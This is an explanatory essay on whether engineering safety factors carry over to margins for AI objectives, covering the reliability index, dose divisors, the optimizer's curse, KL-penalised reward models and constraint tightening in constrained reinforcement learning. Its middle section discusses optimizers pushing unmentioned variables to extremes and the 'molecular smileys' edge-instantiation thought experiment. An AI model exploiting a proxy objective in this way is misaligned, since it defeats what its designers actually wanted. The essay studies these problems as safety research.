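# Safety margins for AI objectives: what carries over from engineering safety factors

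## Safety factors and the objectives given to AI systems

A safety factor is the ratio of the load that would make a structure fail to the largest load the structure is meant to bear. Engineers build this reserve of strength into bridges, pressure vessels and aircraft because they never know loads and materials exactly. Designers of AI systems face a related difficulty. They give a system an objective, usually a number to maximize, and the system may push that number past the point where people still like the results. AI researchers have proposed reserves against this, such as limits stricter than the real ones or deductions from a score that may be wrong. Whether these reserves can work for objectives as safety factors do for structures depends on what engineers know when they choose a factor and on how optimizers behave.

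### Factors, margins and two kinds of ignorance

According to *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006), a safety factor of 2 means that a bridge is calculated to resist twice the maximal load to which it will be exposed in practice. If the heaviest traffic it will ever carry weighs 40 tonnes, the calculated limit is 80 tonnes. A safety margin, in the strict sense, is the difference between the two loads, here 40 tonnes. The same margin gives a smaller factor when the loads are larger, so a bridge that carries up to 400 tonnes with a 40-tonne margin has a factor of only 1.1. Margins suit cases where a ratio would mean little, such as the minimum distance that air traffic controllers keep between aircraft.

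Numerical safety factors are fairly recent. Hansson traces the term to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. Builders now commonly design for two or three times the predicted load, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), and food toxicologists have traditionally limited human doses to one hundredth of the highest dose that caused no visible harm in animals.

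None of these numbers is a probability, and Hansson thinks there is a good reason for that. Decision theorists speak of risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and of uncertainty when they don't know them, know them too imprecisely, or can't list the outcomes. A bet at a roulette table is a decision under risk. *Safe Design* gives the choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty, and the abstract of *From the casino to the jungle* gives the decision whether to enter a jungle that may hold unknown dangers. Hansson thinks life is usually more like the jungle. Much of engineering is too. For example, drivers who get better brakes have sometimes driven faster or braked later, and nobody could have given that reaction a meaningful probability before the brakes existed.

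A safety factor guards against loads and materials that are worse than foreseen, for which statistics may exist, and also against bad theory, unknown ways of failing and human error, for which they mostly do not. It is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is itself wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and an analysis in which lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer would fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be a disaster.

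*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) applies this distinction to computing. It defines safety for learning systems as minimizing both the risk and the uncertainty of harms. It criticises the field's basic principle, minimizing average loss on the available data, for ignoring epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge rather than chance.

### What it is to give a system an objective

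A robot that carries supplies around a hospital has a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose its next action from its sensor readings. After each delivery, a program awards it points, called the reward. In reinforcement learning, a training procedure adjusts the policy to increase the total expected reward. The designers may also write down limits, such as the charge in the battery, which are called stated constraints. The hospital has other limits in mind that nobody wrote down, such as keeping to walking pace near patients, and these are unstated constraints. The reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the hospital wants, which is well-supplied wards and nobody hurt.

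The same terms apply to language models, which answer questions in text. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. No one has a formula for a good answer, so developers often learn the proxy from people. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one in each. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. A common method converts the difference between two scores into a predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer. That chance is about 73% for a one-point difference and about 88% for a two-point difference. Finally, the developers train the policy to produce answers that score well.

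Most such schemes add a restraint. The policy starts out as a copy of a reference policy, a model whose behaviour the developers already know, and they subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short:

KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the probability that the new policy gives to answer y, q(y) is the probability that the reference policy gives to it, and the sum runs over all answers. The training procedure then maximizes the expected score minus β times KL, where β sets how much the distance costs.

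An example with two possible answers shows the effect. The reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With β at 1, the best policy gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%. With β at 0.5, the probability is 88%, and the KL from the reference policy is about 0.33. With β at 0.1, the probability exceeds 99.99%, and the penalty barely restrains the policy. At any of these settings, the best policy never gives an answer that has zero probability under the reference policy, because the penalty would be infinite. Unlike a safety margin, which measures distance from a limit, the KL penalty measures distance from a starting point, so even a small step away from the reference policy can cross a limit that is close in that direction.

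### Why the optimum lies on the limits

Back at the hospital, a planning program has to fill the robot's five-hour shift. A heavy delivery earns 3 points and uses 2 units of charge, a light one earns 2 points and uses 1 unit, and each takes half an hour. The battery holds 16 units, and nine light loads are waiting. If x is the number of heavy deliveries and y the number of light ones, the program must make 3x + 2y as large as it can while respecting

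- x + y ≤ 10 (time),
- 2x + y ≤ 16 (charge),
- y ≤ 9 (light loads waiting).

The best plan is six heavy deliveries and four light ones, which scores 26 points. No plan can do better, because the score 3x + 2y is the sum of x + y, which cannot exceed 10, and 2x + y, which cannot exceed 16. A plan must reach both limits to score 26, and this one uses all five hours and all 16 units of charge. Slack is the unused part of a limit. This plan has no slack in time or charge, but it has a slack of five in light loads, so the limit on light loads does not affect the answer.

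The best point would lie on a limit with other numbers too, because from any point strictly inside the limits the program could score higher by adding a little more of either kind of delivery. The exception is an objective that peaks inside the permitted region, as the penalised language model's does. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would give the top-scoring answer a probability of 1, the upper limit, but with the penalty the best probability is below 1.

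In practical design, optima that leave slack in every constraint seem uncommon. *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* (2024) checks nine real-world design problems, including a welded beam, a pressure vessel and a gas compressor, and finds at least one active constraint (one with no slack) at every optimum. A speed reducer has two active constraints out of eleven, and a cantilever beam has one out of 21. According to the paper, optima reach these constraints because physical limits usually cap performance. Adding a safety margin does not change this pattern. In a small design problem in *A Novel Reliability-based Robust Design Multi-objective Optimization Formulation Applied in Chemical Engineering* (2020), the optimizer has to meet its constraints with about 99.86% reliability, and two of the three stricter requirements still end up with no slack.

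The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) shows how to calculate each limit's shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable result changes as the limit moves. Another half hour would raise the robot's best score by one point, to 27, with five heavy and six light deliveries. One more unit of charge would also add one point, but having a tenth light load available would add nothing. The same rates apply when a limit is tightened, so holding back 2 units of charge for safety lowers the best score by 2 points.

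A plan with no slack is fragile because the figures in it are estimates. Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, measured this fragility for a pair of telecommunication satellites that share a launcher. They maximized how long one satellite could hold its position in orbit. The best design lasted 20.43 years and sat exactly on two limits, one on the time taken to climb to the final orbit and one on the propellant loaded. Then they let 18 uncertain quantities vary, such as the efficiency of the thrusters and the accuracy of the propellant gauge. The design broke each of these two limits in about 50% of the simulated cases, but practically never broke the limits that had slack. A rate near 50% is expected for a design exactly on a limit, because errors in either direction are about equally likely and those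 in one direction break the limit.

### What the objective leaves out

The hospital's problem doesn't include speed. Suppose the robot can go faster than walking pace without using extra battery charge, so that a delivery takes 25 minutes instead of 30. A program free to choose the speed will fit twelve deliveries into the shift, four heavy and eight light, and score 28 instead of 26. It will choose the motor's top speed, or at least a speed high enough to fit in the most deliveries, because the problem doesn't account for patients walking in the corridors.

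Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, wrote in a comment on Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014) that a system optimizing a function that depends on only some of the variables will often set the remaining, unconstrained variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, he added, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, where you get exactly what you ask for.

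Russell said that omitted variables "often" end up at extreme values, and a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives one set of conditions under which this is certain. The paper considers a world with several attributes that people value, all drawing on shared resources, and a proxy that counts only some of them and strictly increases with each one it counts. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can raise the proxy by moving resources from it to a counted attribute. The delivery plan ended up at its limits for the same reason. The theorem's result depends on the shared resources. An omitted variable that has no effect on the score, such as the robot's colour, could end up anywhere.

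Edge instantiation is the worry that, in more capable systems, the best-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme that people would not recognise as what they asked for. The standard example comes from an early exchange about how to give AI systems good goals. Bill Hibbard suggested the goal of making humans smile, with smiles learned from pictures, and Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such a system would fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Because the goal rewards the number of smiles and no one thought to specify their size, the system scores highest by making each smile as small as possible.

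The molecular smileys example is a thought experiment, and the claim that edge instantiation will be a serious practical problem that survives most simple repairs is a hypothesis about advanced systems. Its proponents agree that the problem is much less severe in weaker ones. A program that can only choose among the corridors of one hospital has few extremes to find. One that searches a wider space of plans may find a higher-scoring extreme, possibly after a long period in which its answers looked normal. The robot's speed is enough to show the point that matters for safety margins, without the thought experiment. If a variable appears in no constraint, the problem sets no limit on it, so there is no limit from which to keep a margin.

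### The optimizer's curse

The discussion so far has treated the scores as correct, but usually they are estimates too. An optimizer that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this second problem its name.

Take ten delivery plans that are all truly worth 100 points. A simulator estimates the value of each with an independent, normally distributed error, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. No single estimate is biased. Yet the highest of the ten falls below 100 only if all ten do, which happens once in 1,024 times. On average the highest estimate is 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, so the program announces a plan worth about 115 points and the hospital gets 100. The excess grows with the number of options, though ever more slowly. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture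 Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures:

| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the one chosen, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With a thousand options, the figure would be about 3.2. It grows this slowly because normal distributions have thin tails. Growth is faster for distributions in which very large errors are more common.

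The proof does not require normally distributed errors. The chosen option is the one with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The chosen option's estimate is therefore at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So its overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the best option's. Each estimate is unbiased, so the best option's overestimate averages zero, and the chosen option's must average zero or more.

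Ten equal options are close to the worst case. If the options differ in true value, the best one often wins on merit and the overestimate shrinks, although less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They revised their figures in a 2007 correction. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, and the right option is chosen 73% of the time. When the true values lie three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07 standard deviations. Errors that the options share also weaken the effect. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess shifts all the estimates together, so they are all wrong but no plan gains an unfair advantage.

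Choosing the option with the highest estimate may still be right, as it is when all the estimates are equally reliable and nothing else distinguishes the options, but it is then a mistake to believe the estimate itself. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the choice suffers too, because the highest estimate will tend to come from the option people know least about. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) connects the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a machine learning model looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data. A reward model is also an estimate, and a policy trained to score well on it is searching among a vast number of possible answers.

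Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one believed beforehand. If plans of this kind are worth 100 points on average with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's errors have the same spread, then a plan estimated at 115 should be valued at 107.5, halfway between the estimate and the average. Ben-Haim reports that the remedy works but asks where the probability distributions would come from. In Hansson's terms, it is a remedy for risk, because under uncertainty somebody has to make up the numbers that go into it.

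The two properties can also combine. In the satellite study, every design was subject to the same kind of error, and the design on the limit failed about half the time. If errors differ between candidates, an optimizer will favour those whose use of time or propellant has been underestimated, because they appear to stay within the limit and score well. The chance of breaking the limit can then rise above one half.

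Sapin and colleagues cut their failure rate from 50% to 0.01% or less by moving each of the two limits inward by three standard deviations, which took about a year off the satellite's 20.43 years. When they instead put the probabilities into the optimization itself, they lost about four months and kept the failure rate below 0.3%. Both methods needed limits that someone had written down and a measured or assumed spread of error around them. The hospital planner has both for its battery and could hold back a few units of charge, but it has neither for the speed in the corridors. For a reward model that may misjudge an answer in ways no one has thought of, it is unclear what units a reserve would be measured in. It therefore remains an open question where in an objective a reserve could be put and how to decide its size.

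## How engineers set the size of a margin

Engineers must know what a safety factor should protect against before they can choose its size. Hansson lists five sources of failure, all of which can threaten a footbridge. A festival crowd may weigh more than the designer assumed, or the steel mill may deliver a weak batch. The buckling formula may overestimate the load the bridge can carry. Wind may make the deck sway in a way nobody has studied, or a draughtsman may misplace a decimal point.

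A single safety factor usually guards against only one way of failing. A beam may need one factor against plastic deformation, in which it bends and stays bent, and another against fatigue, in which repeated loads make cracks grow. Some factors compare lifetimes instead of loads. If engineers expect an aircraft part to last 40,000 flights and the airline replaces it after 10,000, the factor is 4, but this doesn't measure whether the part would survive one very hard landing. Steel added to prevent bending may not help against a kind of failure that nobody foresaw.

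For a long time, engineers set margins mostly from experience. *Margins in design*, a review of the engineering literature by Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), quotes the French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor, who in 1729 advised builders to make walls a quarter thicker to allow for unknowns. In 1932 an engineer named Shanley, who had to put the American airworthiness rules on a rational basis, introduced a factor of 1.5 based on the properties of earlier aircraft with good service records. He noted that the number was not sacred. Brahma and colleagues doubt that a single standard method exists even now, because the right margin depends on how people will use the product, how long it must last and what the regulations require.

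### Partial safety factors

A single factor of 2 lumps together every doubt about a beam. Many building codes separate the doubts about the load from those about the resistance, which is the load the beam can bear before it fails. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe the procedure. The engineer first replaces each uncertain quantity with one cautious figure, its characteristic value. For a load, this is often the value that it stays below 95% of the time, and for a resistance, the value that 95% of such beams exceed. The engineer then multiplies the characteristic load S by one partial factor and divides the characteristic resistance R by another, both at least 1. The beam passes if

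S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

where γ_S and γ_R are the two partial factors.

Suppose a beam has an average resistance of 200 kilonewtons and carries a load that averages 100. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20. The characteristic load is then 133 and the characteristic resistance 167. With partial factors of 1.1, the engineer compares a load of 146 with a resistance of 152, and the beam passes. The partial factors can be this small when the overall factor is 2 because the characteristic values already contain much of the reserve.

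A partial factor can be a product of smaller ones, such as one for measurement error, one for model error and one for the number of people who will be in or near the structure. Because factors multiply, the combined margin can grow quickly. Brahma and colleagues report that teams working on the same product often add reserves without knowing what the other teams have added. If five teams each add 10% to the same requirement, the total reserve is 61%.

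### The reliability index

To decide whether 1.1 is enough, engineers need some way of relating the factors to the chance of failure. The beam fails when the load exceeds the resistance, that is, when resistance minus load falls below zero. This difference averages 100 in the example. If load and resistance vary independently, its standard deviation is the square root of 20² + 20², or 28.3. The reliability index is the number of standard deviations between the average and zero:

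index = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

where μ stands for an average and σ for a standard deviation. UBC's *Slides on The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) credit this formula to a 1969 paper by C. A. Cornell. When both quantities follow normal distributions, the index translates directly into a probability of failure. The following table compares the beam with a second one whose load and resistance vary twice as much.

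| | First beam | Second beam |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance | 200 | 200 |
| Average load | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of each | 20 | 40 |
| Safety factor (ratio of averages) | 2 | 2 |
| Safety margin (difference of averages) | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability index | 3.54 | 1.77 |
| Probability of failure | about 0.0002 | about 0.04 |

The second beam is almost 200 times as likely to fail as the first, even though both have the same safety factor and the same margin. To judge whether a reserve is adequate, engineers therefore need to know the size of the errors it has to absorb.

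Codes of practice set targets for the reliability index. According to *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014), the target in the European building code is 3.8 over a working life of 50 years, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target is 4.3 where a collapse would have grave consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be less serious.

Code writers can work backwards from a target reliability index to the partial factors. The first beam's index is 3.54, slightly below the target of 3.8. To reach the target with the same spreads, it would need an average resistance of about 207.5. Such a beam would be most likely to fail with the load and resistance both at about 154. The characteristic load is 133, so the load factor must be 154/133, or 1.16. The characteristic resistance is now 175, so the resistance factor must be 175/154, or 1.14.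 The original beam passed with factors of 1.1 but fails with these.

How to choose the target is less clear. In theory, designers should minimize the cost of building plus the probability of failure times the cost of failure, so the target should be higher where extra safety is cheaper. Vrouwenvelder points out that the European target does not depend on what extra safety costs, and that one can't tell from the code whether the number rests on economics or on protecting lives. He regards this as an unsolved problem. Engineers can also start from existing practice. NIST, the American standards institute, calculated the indices of existing reinforced concrete designs before proposing new criteria for such designs.

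### Dividing a dose

Toxicologists can't give people rising doses of a chemical until someone falls ill, so they start from the highest dose that doesn't harm animals. They traditionally divide that dose by 100, which combines a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals and another factor of 10 because some people, such as pregnant women, may be more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 30 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people becomes 0.3 milligrams per kilogram. Clausen and Cantwell list further divisors for studies that were too short, for missing kinds of evidence and for whatever else an expert thinks relevant. If the rat study lasted 90 days instead of two years, a divisor of 3 would lower the limit to 0.1 milligrams per kilogram.

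The method assumes that a smaller dose is never more dangerous than a larger one, which Clausen and Cantwell call a monotonicity assumption. They note that this is controversial, because toxicologists discuss cases of hormesis, in which a substance causes more of some harm at a low dose than at a higher one. Iron is a simpler counterexample. Too much poisons people and too little makes them anaemic, so dividing a harmless daily intake by 100 would produce a harmful one.

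A standard divisor can also be too small for the uncertainty in the evidence. In a hypothetical example from Clausen and Cantwell, the highest harmless dose in a study of rats is 4 mg/kg, and other data suggest that people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. Combining the errors in both studies puts the highest harmless dose for people between about 0.15 and 33 mg/kg, with at least 90% confidence. Dividing 4 by the usual 10 for differences between species gives 0.4 mg/kg, which could be more than twice the highest harmless dose. With less data, the range would be wider, but the default divisor would still be 10.

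Clausen and Cantwell defend such a rule because regulators often have to give a figure before the evidence can support one. A fixed rule at least makes their guesses systematic, and people can revise it openly if it works badly.

### Should probabilities replace factors?

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962) argued that the probability of failure should replace the conventional safety factor. Load and resistance both vary, so their ratio does too, and a single value such as 2 is only the middle of a distribution. The two beams in the table support this argument because they have the same safety factor but are not equally safe.

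However, the probability of failure depends on the tails of the distributions, where engineers have the least data. Hansson mentions that engineers often can't tell from measurements whether a gamma or a lognormal distribution better describes a material's properties, because the two curves nearly coincide in the middle and separate in the tails. For the first beam, with the same averages and standard deviations, gamma distributions give a failure probability of about 0.0004 and lognormal ones about 0.0007, which is a tolerable difference. But if the average resistance rises to 300, the probability is roughly 7 in 10 billion with gamma distributions and 5 in 100 million with lognormal ones, about 70 times as high. The safer the beam, the more its calculated failure probability depends on which distribution engineers assume.

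Testing is a poor way to show that a failure probability is very low. To be 95% confident that a beam's failure probability is no higher than 0.0002, engineers would have to load about 15,000 beams without any failing.

Errors in the theory are a further problem, because a distribution of steel strengths doesn't include the chance that the buckling formula is wrong. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. In their view, probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications it can't give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

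Defenders of the probabilistic approach reply that structural reliability analysts generally treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they don't need a long record of collapses to justify it. Vrouwenvelder explains that this lets them combine chance variation and missing knowledge in one calculation and update the result after an inspection. The method should in principle cover every uncertainty, but he writes that in practice engineers still leave human error to quality assurance and guard against overlooked hazards by designing structures in which local damage doesn't spread into a total collapse.

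The two sides therefore disagree less about practice than the 1962 argument implies. Codes keep the factors and use probabilities to set them. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) had already proposed combining an allowable risk with an extra factor for incomplete information. The 1962 paper was right that a safety factor alone is a bad way to compare designs whose loads and materials vary by different amounts. But a calculated probability of 7 in 100,000 does not predict how many bridges will collapse, because the calculation omits much of what makes them collapse.

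### Five conditions for a well-set margin

These methods depend on five conditions, which are easy to overlook because beams and bridges usually meet them.

1. **Someone has named the failure.** A factor against bending starts from the load at which the beam bends for good, and a dose limit starts from a particular harm in a particular study. If nobody has named a failure, engineers have no figure to multiply or divide.

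2. **People can measure the quantity that leads to the failure.** Kilonewtons and milligrams have a true zero, so it makes sense to speak of half the load or a tenth of the dose. Many scores do not. Adding 10 to all of a reward model's scores changes none of its predictions about which answer people will prefer, but it turns scores of 4 and 2, a ratio of 2, into 14 and 12, a ratio of 1.17.

3. **They know which direction is safe.** More steel has to make the beam stronger, and less of a chemical has to be less harmful. Where both extremes are dangerous, as with iron, a bigger reserve against one brings the other closer.

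4. **There is a record of errors or failures.** The standard deviation of 20 in the beam example has to come from measurements, and Shanley's 1.5 came from aircraft that had flown safely. The structural engineer Galambos writes that factors of safety evolved from past successes and failures as well as from research. Without such a record people can still pick a number, but they can't tell whether it is large enough. Brahma and colleagues cite a 1958 report on military equipment that proposed a "factor of ignorance" for unknown contingencies, which could be as high as 10.

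5. **The load does not seek out the weak point.** Snow falls on a roof without regard to which beam is weakest. Vrouwenvelder lists vandalism and terrorist attacks among the foreseeable actions on a structure, but leaves them out of his analysis because they are extremely difficult to model. The attackers generally want a load greater than the resistance.

The last condition makes a large difference. Suppose a roof rests on 100 beams like the first one in the table, their strengths vary independently, and a single load falls on one beam. If the load falls on a random beam, that beam fails in about 0.02% of cases. If an attacker who knows all the strengths picks the weakest beam, it fails in about 1.2% of cases, nearly 60 times as often. The load is equally heavy in both cases, and the ratio of average resistance to average load is still 2.

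An optimizer is more like the attacker than the snow in this respect. It does not intend harm, but because of the optimizer's curse, its search tends to end on a plan whose score is a large overestimate. A margin sized for typical errors may be too small for the errors this search selects.

### An early transfer to machine learning

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, made an early attempt to carry these ideas over to systems that learn from data. He started from Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, who had sorted 24 principles of safety engineering into four categories, one of them safety reserves. He and Homa Alemzadeh then expanded the idea in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*. Both papers express a reserve as a worst case, in one of two forms:

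max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R\*(θ) ]

Here h is the model the designers are considering, and θ is something they don't know, such as how common a disease is among future patients. R(h, θ) is the model's risk, or average loss, for a given θ. R\*(θ) is the risk of the best model they could have chosen if they had known θ. The designers look for a model that keeps the worst-case ratio or difference between these two risks small.

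A hospital might have to choose between two diagnostic models without knowing whether its patients will resemble those of a city clinic or a rural one. The first two columns show average losses.

| | City patients | Rural patients | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible model | 1 | 6 | | |
| Model A | 1 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Model A has the better worst-case ratio and model B has the better worst-case difference, so the hospital's choice depends on which kind of reserve it prefers. Varshney thinks worst cases matter most when a model will serve only a few patients, because good average performance does little to reassure them.

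Varshney's ratio is less like a safety factor than the formulas make it appear. A bridge's safety factor compares its load with the load at which it would fail, so it measures how far the bridge is from failure. Varshney's ratio compares a model with the best available model. If every model does badly on rural patients, the best one still has a perfect ratio of 1 for them, even though it may be too dangerous to use.

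Both papers also propose a safety factor for fairness, the ratio of a protected group's risk of harm to everyone else's. The first paper requires this ratio to be at least 4/5, and the second requires it to be at most 5/4. Only the second requirement limits the harm to the protected group. The first probably reflects the four-fifths rule from American employment practice, which sets a minimum for the rate at which employers select members of a protected group. A minimum protects the group there because selection is a benefit, but a ratio of harms needs a maximum.

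A more basic limitation is that the designers have to describe θ before they can look for its worst value. The papers suggest using θ for the proportions of different classes in the data, errors in the labels, and the kinds of cases the model will handle. In each case, the designers already know what might be wrong, but not how much. If the hospital in the example later opens a ward for premature babies, who resemble neither group of patients, the worst case in the table won't include them, however strict a ratio the hospital has demanded. The designers could add a third column for these babies, but only if they recognized them as a separate group.

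## Tightening the stated constraints in reinforcement learning

A hospital that doesn't want its delivery robot to crowd patients can state a constraint, such as a limit on the seconds per shift that the robot spends within a metre of a patient. Constraint tightening means training the robot against a limit stricter than the real one, so that errors in learning don't push it past the real limit. The gap between the two limits closely resembles an engineer's safety margin, because both limits are values of the same measurable quantity.

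### Constrained Markov decision processes

Researchers usually state such problems as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of

- the states the robot can be in, such as its position, cargo and battery charge,
- the actions it can take in each state,
- the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action,
- a reward and a cost for each combination of state and action, and
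- a limit d on the total cost.

An episode is one run through the task, here a five-hour shift. Let R(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns in an average episode, and C(π) its average total cost. The problem is then to

maximize R(π) while keeping C(π) ≤ d.

The hospital sets d at 25 seconds. For the moment, assume that the robot always moves at walking pace.

If the designers knew all the probabilities and costs, they could calculate the best policy directly. It would normally use all 25 seconds, just as the best delivery plan used all the battery charge. In practice, the learning algorithm has to estimate costs and probabilities from experience, so a policy that appears to cost exactly 25 seconds may cost more. Tightening replaces the constraint with

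C(π) ≤ d − κ

where κ (kappa) is the margin.

### How the margin absorbs errors

If a cost estimate can be too low by at most e seconds, a policy with an estimated cost of at most d − κ has a true cost of at most d − κ + e. This is within the limit d whenever κ is at least e, but finding e is difficult.

If the time near patients varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the average of 100 shifts has a standard error of 2 seconds. With normally distributed errors, the estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true average only 5% of the time, so a margin of 3.3 seconds gives 95% confidence for a single policy. The designers would accept the policy only if its estimated average time near patients was 21.7 seconds or less. Averaging four times as many shifts would halve both the standard error and the margin.

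This margin is too small when an algorithm searches through several policies. Suppose ten candidates each have a true cost just over 25 seconds, and the errors in their estimates are independent. Each has a 5% chance of passing the tightened limit, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If any pass, the algorithm will choose one of them, and that policy will break the real limit. This is the optimizer's curse, applied to costs instead of rewards. To keep the chance that any of the ten wrongly passes below 5%, the designers can allow each policy a 0.5% chance, which requires a margin of 2.58 standard errors, or about 5.2 seconds.

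| Policies compared | Margin for 95% confidence in all of them | Highest acceptable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 seconds | 21.7 seconds |
| 10 | 5.2 seconds | 19.8 seconds |
| 1,000 | 7.8 seconds | 17.2 seconds |

A learning algorithm chooses among infinitely many policies, so it can't budget for them one by one. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, solve this by adding a reserve to the cost of each state and action instead:

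padded cost = estimated cost + (1 + H·|S|) · √(Z / N)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| is the number of states, and N is the number of times the robot has tried that action in that state at that step. Z grows only logarithmically with the problem's size and the number of episodes. The multiplier is large because the padding must also cover errors in the estimated probabilities of the next state. A policy's total cost depends only on these costs and probabilities, so sufficient padding covers every policy at once.

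The padding is thinner where the robot has more experience. After 100 tries, it is a tenth of what it was after one. By contrast, the algorithm adds a bonus to rewards where they are uncertain, because otherwise the robot would have little incentive to explore. Liu and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designers can set as close to 1 as they like, the policy's average cost stays within the limit in every episode of training.

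### A margin that shrinks during training

Many algorithms enforce the limit with a penalty: they maximize the reward minus λ points for each second near a patient, then raise λ if the cost was above the limit and lower it if it was below. The policy's cost can therefore swing above and below the limit during training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that, for one such algorithm, the average excess over the limit after T rounds of training shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. If the algorithm aims at d − κ instead of d, and κ is at least as large as this excess, the average cost ends at or below d. As T grows, κ can shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

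A margin of this kind need not slow learning much. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) also use a margin proportional to 1/√T. They report that their method needs data proportional to 1/ε² to come within ε of the best reward, while the best previous method without violations needed data proportional to 1/ε⁵. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data instead of 32.

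They tested their method on a simulated queue with room for five customers and two constraints, one on the speed of service and one on arrivals. Their formula gives a margin of only about 0.0075 after 100,000 steps. Over 200 runs with this margin, the average constraint values stayed within the limits, and the reward was similar to that without the margin.

The margin can't always shrink to zero. A small problem allows a table with an entry for every state and action, but larger problems need a neural network or another formula that can't represent every policy exactly. To cover the resulting approximation error, *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) adds a term to κ that more data doesn't reduce. The proof assumes a bound on this error, so the designers would have to supply a figure for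 it.

A simulation with ten states and five actions used a margin of 0.5. The algorithm kept violating the constraint until the margin was added, and the reward converged similarly in both cases. However, no policy in that problem could exceed the required constraint value by more than 1.45, so the margin took up at least a third of the available room.

Margins derived from theory can also be far too large to use. Liu and colleagues give an explicit formula for a shrinking margin in a second algorithm. In a problem with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, where each step costs at most 1, no episode can cost more than 10. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin above 10 for roughly the first 450 million episodes, and below 1 only after about 50 billion. The formula's constants come from a worst-case proof, which shows how fast a margin can shrink, but a designer still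 has to find a usable number by measurement or trial.

### The price of a margin

Suppose the best policy within the real limit earns 26 points a shift and uses all 25 seconds. The hospital also has a cautious policy that sends the robot through service corridors. It earns only 18 points because the routes are longer, but it uses only 5 seconds. This policy is strictly safe, meaning that it stays below the limit, and its margin of 20 seconds is written ξ (xi).

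A simple way to meet a tightened limit is to mix the two policies. Before each shift, the robot uses the cautious policy with probability p and the best policy otherwise. The average cost is then

(1 − p) · d + p · (d − ξ) = d − p·ξ

which equals d − κ when p = κ/ξ. With a margin of 5.2 seconds, p is 5.2/20, or 26%. The average cost falls to 19.8 seconds and the average reward to 23.9 points. The best policy within the tightened limit earns at least as much as this mixture, so in general

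reward lost ≤ (κ/ξ) · (R\* − R₀)

where R\* is the reward of the best policy within the real limit and R₀ that of the cautious one. In the example, the margin costs at most 2.1 points out of 26. Designers who don't know R\* can replace the difference with the largest possible reward, as Liu and colleagues do.

Ding and colleagues use the same gap to bound the best value of the fine λ, which is the limit's shadow price. Here that value is at most 8/20, or 0.4 points per second. It tends to rise as the margin grows, because the designers give up the seconds with the lowest return first. The mixture caps the total as long as κ is no larger than ξ.

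### Why a known safe policy matters

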